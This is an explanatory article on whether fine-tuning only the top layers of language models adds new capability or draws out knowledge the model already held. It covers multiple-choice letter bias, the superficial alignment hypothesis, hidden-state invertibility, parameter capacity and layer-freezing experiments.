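# Fine-tuning only the top layers of language models, and whether the gains are new capability or access to old knowledge

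## What it means for a model to know an answer it does not give

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The kinds that need less compute change only a small part of the model, such as its last few layers. A model often scores higher on a benchmark after such training. The training may have given the model knowledge or skill it lacked, or it may have changed how the model expresses what it had already learned. In the second case, the earlier score underestimated the model, which is a problem for anyone who uses test scores to judge what a model can do.

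### From text to a probability for every next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", for example, "all" might get 0.44 and "the" 0.33. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

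Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. A training program shows it text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining isn't designed to teach facts, but a model can hardly predict the end of "The square root of 4 is" or "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" without some arithmetic and literary history in its weights. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model.

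Most current language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer takes in these vectors, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes a new vector for each token to the next layer. This vector is the hidden state. After the last layer, a single matrix, the output projection, turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

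$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The top layers are the ones nearest the output. Anything the lower layers compute about a question has to pass through the top layers and the output projection before it can appear in the model's answer.

### Changing the weights, or only the prompt

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of examples, usually questions with the desired answers. It can update every weight, or keep the weights in some layers fixed ("frozen") and train only the others. In experiments on older models, training only some layers had already produced much of the gain from updating every weight.

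LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. These amount to less than 1% of a model's parameters, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The matrices can be added to every layer, so LoRA is not limited to the top layers.

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model's weights don't change. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still improve the results. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model the task and the form the answer should take.

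### Scoring a multiple-choice question

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, has four-option questions from 57 subjects. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An evaluation program gives the model the question and the options, labelled A to D, followed by "Answer:". It then takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer, and ignores everything else the model has computed.

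Suppose C is the right answer on a multiple-choice question, and a model gives C a probability of 0.30 and A a probability of 0.35. The benchmark marks the model wrong, but the model may have given A 0.35 partly because of the letter itself. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as the product of the model's preference for that letter, whatever text stands beside it, and its support for the option's content.

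$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

The numbers for the letter preference are invented. Dividing by them gives the support for the content, and the last column rescales the results to add up to 1, apart from rounding.

| Option | Observed probability | Letter preference | Observed ÷ preference | Support for content |
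|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| C (right) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Option A has less support than B and wins only because the model prefers its letter. C, the correct answer, overtakes A once the score $z$ for the token "A" drops by more than ln(0.35/0.30), about 0.15, relative to the score for "C". A slight adjustment to the output projection or the top layers can do that without adding any fact about the subject to the model. The same adjustment doesn't help on a question where all four options have equal support, because removing the letter preference leaves them tied at 0.25.

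The split rests on the assumption that the order of the options does not affect the support for their content. The letter preference is well documented. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 right answers under each letter, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Zheng and colleagues found that moving every right answer to A raised the model's MMLU score from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

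The direction and size of the bias vary between models. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to choose C. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports models that avoid D, though its test could not separate avoidance of the letter from avoidance of the last position. *MORABLES* (2025) reports little or no effect in GPT-4o and some in Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

Removing a model's preference for certain answer positions does not guarantee higher accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters and had GPT-3.5-turbo write out its chosen answer, the imbalance between the four positions shrank from 5.5 points to 1.0, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 66.7%. Presumably the bias had produced some correct answers by luck as well as some errors.

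### What "know" and "can" mean for a model

Whether the model in the example knew the answer all along depends on how we define knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the field has no agreed definition.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as stored information about the training data, abstracted from the form in which it appeared. A model that can complete the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" but can't use the fact in other contexts has memorized something but lacks this knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that researchers can compute. They pair each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, score the answers with a method that draws on the model, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model knows a fact perfectly if this share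 is 1 for every phrasing of the question.

The result depends on the scoring method by design, so the same model can get different results on the same question. In the example above, the letter probabilities rank C above B and D but below A, so the share is two thirds. The support for the content ranks C above all three, so the share is 1.

Latent knowledge is information in a model's weights that ordinary prompting does not reliably bring out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, test for it by asking a model for the identifier of a medical or biological term, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They count a fact as latent if the model gets it wrong when it always takes the most probable next token, but gets it right at least once in 50 random samples. This works because a model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit number by chance. The same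 criterion would be useless for four-option questions, because blind guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 50 tries.

"Capability" is a broader term than "knowledge" because it covers skills as well as facts. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried, but this leaves open what trying means for a neural network. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more practically, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failed item is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misread the answer.

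Elicitation brings out an ability or knowledge that the model already has, while teaching is training that gives it one it did not have. This distinction is hard to apply because a language model gives almost any string of tokens some probability above zero, so the base model could nearly always have produced the answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They call it elicitation if training makes behaviour within that range more frequent, and creation, their term for teaching, if training extends the range. The boundary depends on the budget, since an answer that turns up once in 500 samples is unlikely to appear in ten samples but easy to find in ten thousand.

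### Why the base score cannot settle it

Two models could have the same strong preference for the letter A, with a weight of 0.85 against 0.05 for each other letter. On every question, the first model gives the content of the right option a support of 0.70 and each wrong option 0.10. The second gives all four options 0.25, so it does not distinguish the right option from the wrong ones. Each model picks the option with the highest product of letter weight and content support. If C is right, the first model's product is 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 for A and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for C, so it answers A. Both models answer A on every question, and both score 25% on a test with the right answers spread evenly over the letters.

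Without the letter preference, the first model scores 100% and the second still scores at chance. The base score did not show this difference. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent capability can look the same as an absent one to anyone who compares only demonstrated behaviour.

A higher score after fine-tuning also does not show whether the model already knew the answers. A model that did not know them could have learned the subject from the training examples and improved just as much. A model can also score higher without knowing anything more, just by learning to write "The answer is X" where the grader expects it. Donoway and colleagues distinguish learning a format, which is quick, from gaining a capability, which takes more data.

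### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The dispute took its present form with *LIMA*, a 2023 paper from Meta. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. People then compared its responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's response to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons between the two.

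The team used this to argue for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment (here, the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches the model which formats to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

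The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis was weaker than its claim required, because people's preferences between responses are a poor measure of whether the responses are correct. An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, criticised the vague wording and the lack of benchmark tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran such tests in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right on a mathematics benchmark and the mathematics copy got 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time. They also found that formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling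 with more.

That is a good argument against judging by style, but a weaker one that fine-tuning teaches the model something new, because mathematics problems may simply be better than general conversation at bringing out mathematics the model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the stalemate to the superficial alignment hypothesis never having defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics could therefore take it to mean that a few examples would bring a model to its best score, which supporters need not accept. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose restating the hypothesis in terms of the length of computer programs. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, thinks that most of the gains are elicitation but that "superficial" is the wrong word for changes this large. He adds that the hardest part is knowing when a skill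 is entirely new.

### Two readings of a gain

On the access reading, the base model already had the knowledge and fine-tuning brought it out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives a strong version of this view. It attributes a large jump in reasoning scores after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples to the model learning to format a reasoning ability it already had, and adds that later training cannot elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. This last point is true by the definition of "elicit". A small number of examples cannot by itself establish the substantive claim that later training does nothing except elicit. Few examples can still contain a lot of text; LIMA's thousand came to about 750,000 tokens.

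If fine-tuning teaches the model something new, such as a fact or a method of solving problems, the score should depend heavily on what the training examples contain. Accuracy should improve little on questions about facts that are not in the data and cannot be inferred from it. If fine-tuning instead gives the model access to knowledge it already had, accuracy on those questions should improve too, and a good prompt or another way of reading out the hidden states should recover much of the gain without changing the weights. Both explanations can be true for different questions in the same benchmark.

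## What training only the last layers can and cannot change

Training only the top layers of a model leaves the lower layers exactly as they were after pretraining. Tests often cover facts that the training data leave out, and a gain on such a test is a good reason, under certain conditions, to conclude that training elicited knowledge the model already had. The unchanged lower layers and the small size of the trained part are much weaker reasons for that conclusion than they look.

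### Freezing everything below a cut

Number the layers from 1, nearest the input, to *L*, nearest the output. The procedure is then:

1. Choose a layer *k* as the cut. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so a cut at *k* = 28 leaves four layers to train.
2. Freeze layers 1 to *k*, along with the table that turns each token into its first vector.
3. Run each training example through the frozen part, which gives a hidden state at layer *k* for every token.
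4. Pass these hidden states through the remaining layers and the output projection, compare the predicted probabilities with the right answer, and adjust only the weights above the cut.

Write $h_k(x)$ for the hidden states that the frozen part produces from a text $x$, and $g_\phi$ for the layers above the cut, with weights $\phi$. The scores for the next token are

$$z(x) = W\, g_\phi\big(h_k(x)\big)$$

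Training changes $\phi$, and also the output projection $W$ if the experimenter chooses to train it. The function $h_k$ doesn't depend on $\phi$, so a given text produces the same hidden states at the cut throughout training, and a program can compute them once and save them.

In some models, training the output projection also changes the input to layer 1. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B use a single matrix both as the table of token vectors and as the output projection, according to the configurations listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). Llama 3.1 8B has two separate matrices, so training its output projection leaves the token vectors unchanged.

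Training only the top layers can also change what the frozen lower layers compute, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the most extreme version of the procedure, in which every layer stays frozen and only the output projection changes. The researchers trained the projection of Llama 2 base models to imitate the token probabilities of the finished chat models. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the 7B model's score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, while the chat model scored 23.0%.

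One of the problems asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new projection, the model began with "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the right number of dozens. The frozen layers could evidently do the multiplications once the answer had started correctly. The model then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894, whereas the chat model got the correct total, 694. Chen and colleagues think that a new output projection can't fix this kind of mistake, because addition depends on how the layers below combine the tokens.

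### What the fixed lower layers rule out

The layers above the cut receive only the hidden states $h_k(x)$, and training doesn't change how the frozen layers compute them. These hidden states contain the whole question as well as the results the frozen layers have computed from it, so the trained layers have much more to use than those results.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. More exactly, if the initial weights are random and training consists of any finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability 1

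$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s')$$

for all prompts $s$ and $s'$ up to the maximum length, where $r$ is the final hidden state of the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Transformers consist of very smooth operations, so this distance is either zero for every possible setting of the weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of settings. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting that separates the two prompts, which excludes the first possibility. Random initial weights land in the thin set with probability zero, and they show that gradient steps don't move them into it.

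Rounding in computer arithmetic could make the hidden states of two different prompts identical, so the team also looked for such collisions directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model and found none. They counted only distances below 0.000001 as collisions, and the closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The team also recovered prompts from the hidden states of every token at one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm worked one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until the hidden state matched. It rebuilt all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as one with a single correct answer, where the difficulty is computing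 it efficiently.

If the hidden states at the cut identify the question, then for any rule $F$ that assigns answers to questions, some function $G$ satisfies

$$F(x) = G\big(h_k(x)\big)$$

Large enough top layers could in principle identify the question and answer it from facts that fine-tuning had stored in their own weights. Researchers have written new facts into layers at various depths. So even when the lower layers are fixed, a gain isn't necessarily elicitation of knowledge the model already had.

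The theorem shows that hidden states preserve the question, but not that the lower layers have looked up the answer. Hidden states preserve a question about a person invented yesterday just as well as one about Napoleon. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that, because the information in the input is always there, earlier work has focused on how easy it is to access.

Frozen early layers can limit what the later layers can compute. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) studied networks simpler than language models, made only of fully connected layers with random weights. They proved that if the first layer stays frozen, no setting of the later layers can exactly reproduce even a single-layer target network. LoRA, which can adjust every layer, can reproduce the target with at most about twice as many trained numbers as the target has weights. This is compatible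 with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof because the two rest on different assumptions. Zeng and Lee's inputs vary continuously, and their networks turn negative values into zero, which can give two different inputs the same result. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof covers prompts, which are sequences of separate tokens, and assumes smoother operations.

The lower layers of a pretrained model are also far from random, because pretraining has made much of the information useful for predicting text easy for later layers to use. When training a few top layers produces a large gain, elicitation of existing knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation. This argument depends on the information being easy to access, and it weakens as the experimenter trains more layers and uses more examples.

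### Counting the trained weights

Another argument is that training changed too few weights to have taught the model much. For Llama 3 8B, the numbers don't support this. The model's hidden states have a width of 4,096. Each layer has four attention matrices, which mix in information from earlier tokens, and three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately with an inner width of 14,336. Two of the attention matrices are smaller than the others because the model has only 8 key/value heads for its 32 attention heads. The weights in one layer come to

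$$\underbrace{2 \times 4096^2 + 2 \times 4096 \times 1024}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{3 \times 4096 \times 14336}_{\text{feed-forward}} \approx 218 \text{ million}$$

Four layers have about 872 million parameters. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that MMLU has 14,042 questions. Recording the right choice among four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so the complete answer key takes 28,084 bits, or about 3.5 kilobytes.

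*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per weight by training models on random data, which a model can only memorize. At 2 bits per weight, the answer key would fit in about 14,000 weights, and the four layers could hold about 1.7 billion bits, roughly 62,000 times the size of the key.

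Those estimates come from models trained from scratch, and a small trained part on top of a frozen model might store less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training LoRA matrices on sequences of 64 random tokens, each of which takes 704 bits to encode without the model. If a sequence takes only 100 bits to encode with the trained model, the model has memorized the other 604. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, a LoRA stored about 2.2 bits in each of its 550,000 trained parameters, or 1.2 million bits in all. That is 43 times the size of the MMLU answer key, and the total was still rising when training stopped.

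Tan and colleagues also tested whether this storage relies on pretraining, and found that the trained part can hold plenty of new information even if the frozen part contains no knowledge. At first, a LoRA stored 2.80 bits per trained number on a small pretrained model but only 0.71 on a frozen model of the same shape with random weights. The random model's output scores were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When the researchers added a single trained number that multiplied all the scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits on the random model, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same addition.

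Their LoRA matrices were in every layer, so the exact figures may not hold for the top four, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters. A low parameter count could rule out a memorized answer key only if the trained part had just thousands of parameters. Room for an answer key doesn't mean that training put one there, and usually it can't have, because a properly run experiment keeps the test answers out of the training data.

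### Questions about facts outside the training data

The strongest argument for elicitation applies when a model improves on facts that the fine-tuning data neither state nor imply. The model can't have learned those facts from the data, so it seems it must have known them already.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $A$ be the answer to a held-out question, $D$ the fine-tuning data, $\theta_0$ the weights of the base model and $\theta_1$ the weights after fine-tuning. The training program computes $\theta_1$ from $\theta_0$, $D$ and some random choices that have nothing to do with $A$. No computation can create information about $A$ that its inputs lack, so

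$$I(A;\theta_1 \mid \theta_0) \;\le\; I(A;D \mid \theta_0)$$

Here $I(A;D \mid \theta_0)$ is the number of bits of information the data provide about the answer beyond what the base weights already provide. If it is zero, the left side is also zero, and everything the fine-tuned weights contain about the answer was already in the base weights, possibly in the original weights of the layers above the cut.

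A small example shows how training on one fact can correct a model's answer about another. Suppose a model answers whether a city is a national capital, using a final hidden state with only two numbers. The first is +1 for a large city and −1 for a small one. The second is +1 for a capital and −1 for any other city, so the hidden state contains the right answer. The model answers "yes" if the score $z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$ is above zero, but its output projection has the weights $w = (1, 0)$, so the score depends only on the city's size.

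Now train the output projection on one question, about Canberra, whose hidden state is (−1, +1). The base score is −1, which gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights along the hidden state by the missing probability:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1, 0) + 0.73 \times (-1, +1) = (0.27,\ 0.73)$$

| City | Hidden state | Base score | Base answer | New score | New answer |
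|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (trained) | (−1, +1) | −1 | no (wrong) | +0.46 | yes |
| Istanbul | (+1, −1) | +1 | yes (wrong) | −0.46 | no |
| Paris | (+1, +1) | +1 | yes | +1.00 | yes |
| Bruges | (−1, −1) | −1 | no | −1.00 | no |

The score rises from two out of four to four out of four. The training data didn't mention Istanbul, and Canberra's status has no bearing on whether Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. The update trained the model to use the second of its internal numbers, which helps with every city for which the lower layers have set that number correctly.

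On real benchmarks, a held-out gain can have other causes. Training can raise the score without supplying any information about the facts, for example by teaching the model the answer format that the grader expects. It can also teach the model to prefer certain answers. If C is right on 40% of the questions in both the training set and the test, a model that knows nothing about the subject can go from 25% to 40% by learning to choose C every time. The inequality still holds in a sense, because the data carried a little information about each answer, namely that it was more likely than chance to be C, though this isn't knowledge of the subject.

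Gains in shared skills are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 three-digit additions, and its accuracy on additions it had not seen rose from 77% to about 95%. To estimate how much the LoRA had stored about its particular training examples, they compared how well it compressed the answers to those examples and to unseen additions, with adapters trained on other sums as a control. They found about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per example. So the model hardly memorized the training sums, and stored answers can't explain the gain on new ones. Tan and colleagues say that fine-tuning here mainly adjusts the answer format and fixes errors. We can't tell from the experiment whether fixing those errors meant using an existing method of addition more reliably or acquiring a better one. Keeping the test questions out of the training data rules out less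 for a skill than for a fact, because every solved addition is evidence about how to add.

Some facts can also be inferred from facts in the fine-tuning data. If the data mention that a chemist was born in Lyon, a question about her country of birth is not really held out, even though no training example contains the answer. Random codes are the clearest case at the other extreme. Tan and colleagues planted invented users with random two-digit codes in another training set, and the LoRA stored 92% of the bits in those codes. No amount of such training would help a model predict the code of a user outside the data. Most benchmark questions lie between the codes and the additions, so a held-out gain needs a separate control for each rival explanation before it counts as evidence of elicitation.

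### When the lower layers never retrieve the fact

If top-layer training improves answers to properly held-out facts, the base model very probably already had the knowledge, but a lack of improvement is poor evidence that the knowledge was missing.

In the cities example, suppose the frozen layers leave the second number at 0 when the question is in Japanese. Paris and Istanbul then both have the hidden state (+1, 0), and no choice of output weights can give them different answers. In a real model, their hidden states would still differ because they preserve the city's name, so training on Istanbul could teach the model the right answer for Istanbul. But accuracy on cities outside the training data would not improve unless the layers above the cut could look up the fact themselves, even though the same frozen layers may set the second number correctly for questions in English.

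Much of factual recall seems to happen in the early layers. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of the subject's name, and attention in later layers then extracts the requested attribute from it. Replacing the enriched hidden states in GPT-2 with ones from earlier layers reduced extraction by up to 50%.

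Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a pattern in Llama 3.2 3B similar to the example of a question in another language. They asked the model for facts such as a country's main religion, and applied the output projection to the hidden state of every layer to see which token it would have chosen there. On the questions it got right, the English answer typically became the top token around layer 21 of 28, and the last layers turned it into the language of the question. The model got only 21.3% of the answers right. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the late layers failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer was never the top token.

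Top-layer training with a cut at layer 21 could plausibly repair the failed conversions. It can't repair the larger group, the failed retrievals, if they failed below that layer, as they seem to have. Yet many of those facts were in the model. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts with five solved examples and added the result to the hidden states of new questions, without changing any weights. This worked best at layer 3, far below any cut that would count as top-layer training. Together with a second vector added at layer 21 to help with conversion, it raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The 78.3% probably overstates how often retrieval failed, since an answer can be present in a hidden state without being the top token. The results also come from a single model.

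Questions that combine two facts are another example. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, collected cases in which a model could name the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon, but could not complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that the early layers work out the performer, and only then does the search for the spouse start. By that point the computation may have passed the layers that hold the fact about the spouse. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This produced the right answer in up to 66% of the failures. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, so the figure is an upper limit on what a practical method would achieve.

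*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the explanation, arguing that the shallow layers recall too little of the second fact and that the reinserted hidden state makes up for this. The difference isn't important for top-layer training, because on either account the model has both facts and a better input to the lower layers would help.

We can conclude even less from a failure when the trained part is very shallow. Suppose that the right answer about a city were "yes" whenever the two numbers in its hidden state had the same sign. The hidden state would still determine every answer, but no pair of weights would get them all right: (+1, +1) requires $w_1 + w_2 > 0$, while (−1, −1) requires $w_1 + w_2 < 0$. One more trainable layer could solve the problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues on this ground, because they see no reason to count only what a linear projection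 can read. They found that training only the output projection of OLMo3-7B gave much lower GSM8K scores than other lightweight methods. The layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes most are also not always the best ones to train. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the largest changes in the final layers, but training only the top fifth gave worse results than training the middle.

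Training only the top layers can still get more out of the frozen layers by changing what the model writes. *Layer-Order Inversion* argues that writing out intermediate steps makes the model more likely to recall the relevant knowledge. A model that first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" passes the name through its lower layers, which can then look up his spouse in the usual way. Training the top layers could make the model write that sentence, much as the new output projection made Llama 2 start the bakery problem properly. This can't help on a test like MMLU if the evaluation program reads only the probabilities of the four answer letters, because the model then has to answer before it has written anything.

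## Experiments that train different layers and compare scores

To test what top-layer training does in practice, researchers freeze different parts of the same model, train the rest on the same examples and compare the scores. If the lower layers already compute most of what a task needs, training a few top layers should produce nearly all the gain of training every layer. If training the same number of layers further down produces a much larger gain, those layers did not pass on something useful when they were frozen.

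### How much of the full gain the top layers produce

Lee, Tang and Lin made an early comparison of this kind, using BERT and RoBERTa, in *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019). These models learn by filling in words hidden from a text, and they don't write answers. To use one for a task, researchers add a small classifier on top of the last layer and train it to choose between the task's labels. The classifier starts with random weights, so the model has no meaningful score before this training.

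The tasks came from GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question, in SST-2 whether a film review is positive, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The team froze the token vectors and the first layers of each model, trained everything above them, and averaged the results of five runs.

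The table gives the scores for BERT-base, which has 12 layers. The last column shows the gap recovered, which is the share of the gain from full fine-tuning that a method achieves when it trains less of the model. Gains are measured from a base score, and the table uses the score expected from guessing, which is about 33% on MNLI, 50% on the next three tasks, and 0 on CoLA, which is scored by a correlation instead of accuracy.

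| Task | All 12 layers trained | Last 3 layers trained | Classifier only | Gap recovered by last 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 | 96% |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 95% |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 96% |
| RTE | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 70% |
| CoLA | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 81% |

Lee and colleagues concluded that training a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of the score from training all of them, excluding CoLA, which they treated as an outlier. RoBERTa needed slightly more: 5 of 12 layers in the smaller version and 7 of 24 in the larger.

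Ninety percent of the full score is a lenient standard, because guessing accounts for part of that score. On RTE, training only the last three layers reached 92% of the full score but only 70% of the gain over guessing. In MRPC, another GLUE task, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. With every transformer layer frozen, both sizes of RoBERTa got an F1 score of 81.2, close to 90% of the full score. About 68% of the test pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that labels every pair a paraphrase also gets exactly 81.2. The two RoBERTa classifiers had probably learned only which answer is more common.

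BERT's result on film reviews is better evidence of existing knowledge. The classifier alone reached 84.9%, so the frozen hidden states must have separated most positive reviews from negative ones before any training on reviews. The two larger models did slightly better on this task when the first 12 to 16 of their 24 layers stayed frozen. On MNLI, the classifier alone reached only 56.4%, and training three layers added more than 25 points. The scores don't show whether those layers drew out information that the frozen part had already computed or learned from the examples how to compare two sentences.

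### Replacing pretrained layers with random ones

One way to distinguish new capability from access to old knowledge is to erase what a layer learned in pretraining and test whether the model can still be fine-tuned to score well. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) reset some of BERT's layers to random weights, then trained the whole model on SST-2, QNLI or CoLA. If the score stays high, the training examples were enough to make up for what those layers lost.

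The result depended heavily on the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, or 5,000 for CoLA, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the earlier layers, and the model could largely make up for losing the pretrained weights in the later ones. With 500 examples, it relied more on the pretrained weights in the middle and later layers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a large dataset lets the model learn replacements for those weights.

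The same procedure can be closer to eliciting old knowledge when it uses 500 examples and closer to teaching a new capability when it uses 50,000. Even with 50,000 examples, the new upper layers depend on pretrained lower layers. On QNLI, nearly all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers.

Tamkin and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a frozen layer's hidden states. In the first six layers, the probes did hardly better than chance on all three tasks, yet keeping those layers and randomizing the rest still gave large gains after training. A layer can therefore be necessary for a task even when a simple classifier can't yet predict the answer from its hidden states. When the researchers kept every pretrained layer but shuffled their order, the trained model did little better on average than one that started from random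 weights. Pretraining apparently supplies a sequence of steps that depend on each other.

### Layers chosen by measurement

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, so their top layers specialize in that job. The information that another task needs may be easier to use further down. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, looked for the most suitable layer before training anything. For every layer of RoBERTa-large, they measured how far the hidden states of examples with the same label spread out, compared with the distance between labels:

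$$\nu = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_w \Sigma_b^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels, $\Sigma_w$ is the spread within a label, $\Sigma_b$ is the spread between the labels' averages, and the dagger marks a generalized inverse. A low $\nu$ means that the layer already separates the labels well. For example, suppose that each film review's hidden state is a single number, with a variance of 0.5 among reviews with the same label. If positive reviews average +1 and negative ones −1, the variance between labels is 1 and $\nu$ is 0.25. If the averages are only +0.2 and −0.2, the variance between labels falls to 0.04 and $\nu$ rises to 6.25.

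The lowest values were in layers 13 to 18 of 24, depending on the task. The team then trained up to three layers, ending at the one with the lowest value. This almost always gave significantly higher scores than training the same number of top layers. On MNLI and QNLI, adapters (small trainable networks inserted into a layer) in two or three middle layers matched adapters in all 24.

Xie and colleagues got better scores when they left the classifier on top of the model than when they moved it down to the best layer, so the frozen layers above the trained ones still helped. This result supports the view that fine-tuning gives access to old knowledge, but it also counts against top-layer training as a test of that view. The base model separated the labels best in its middle layers, and training only the top layers would have recovered less of that information.

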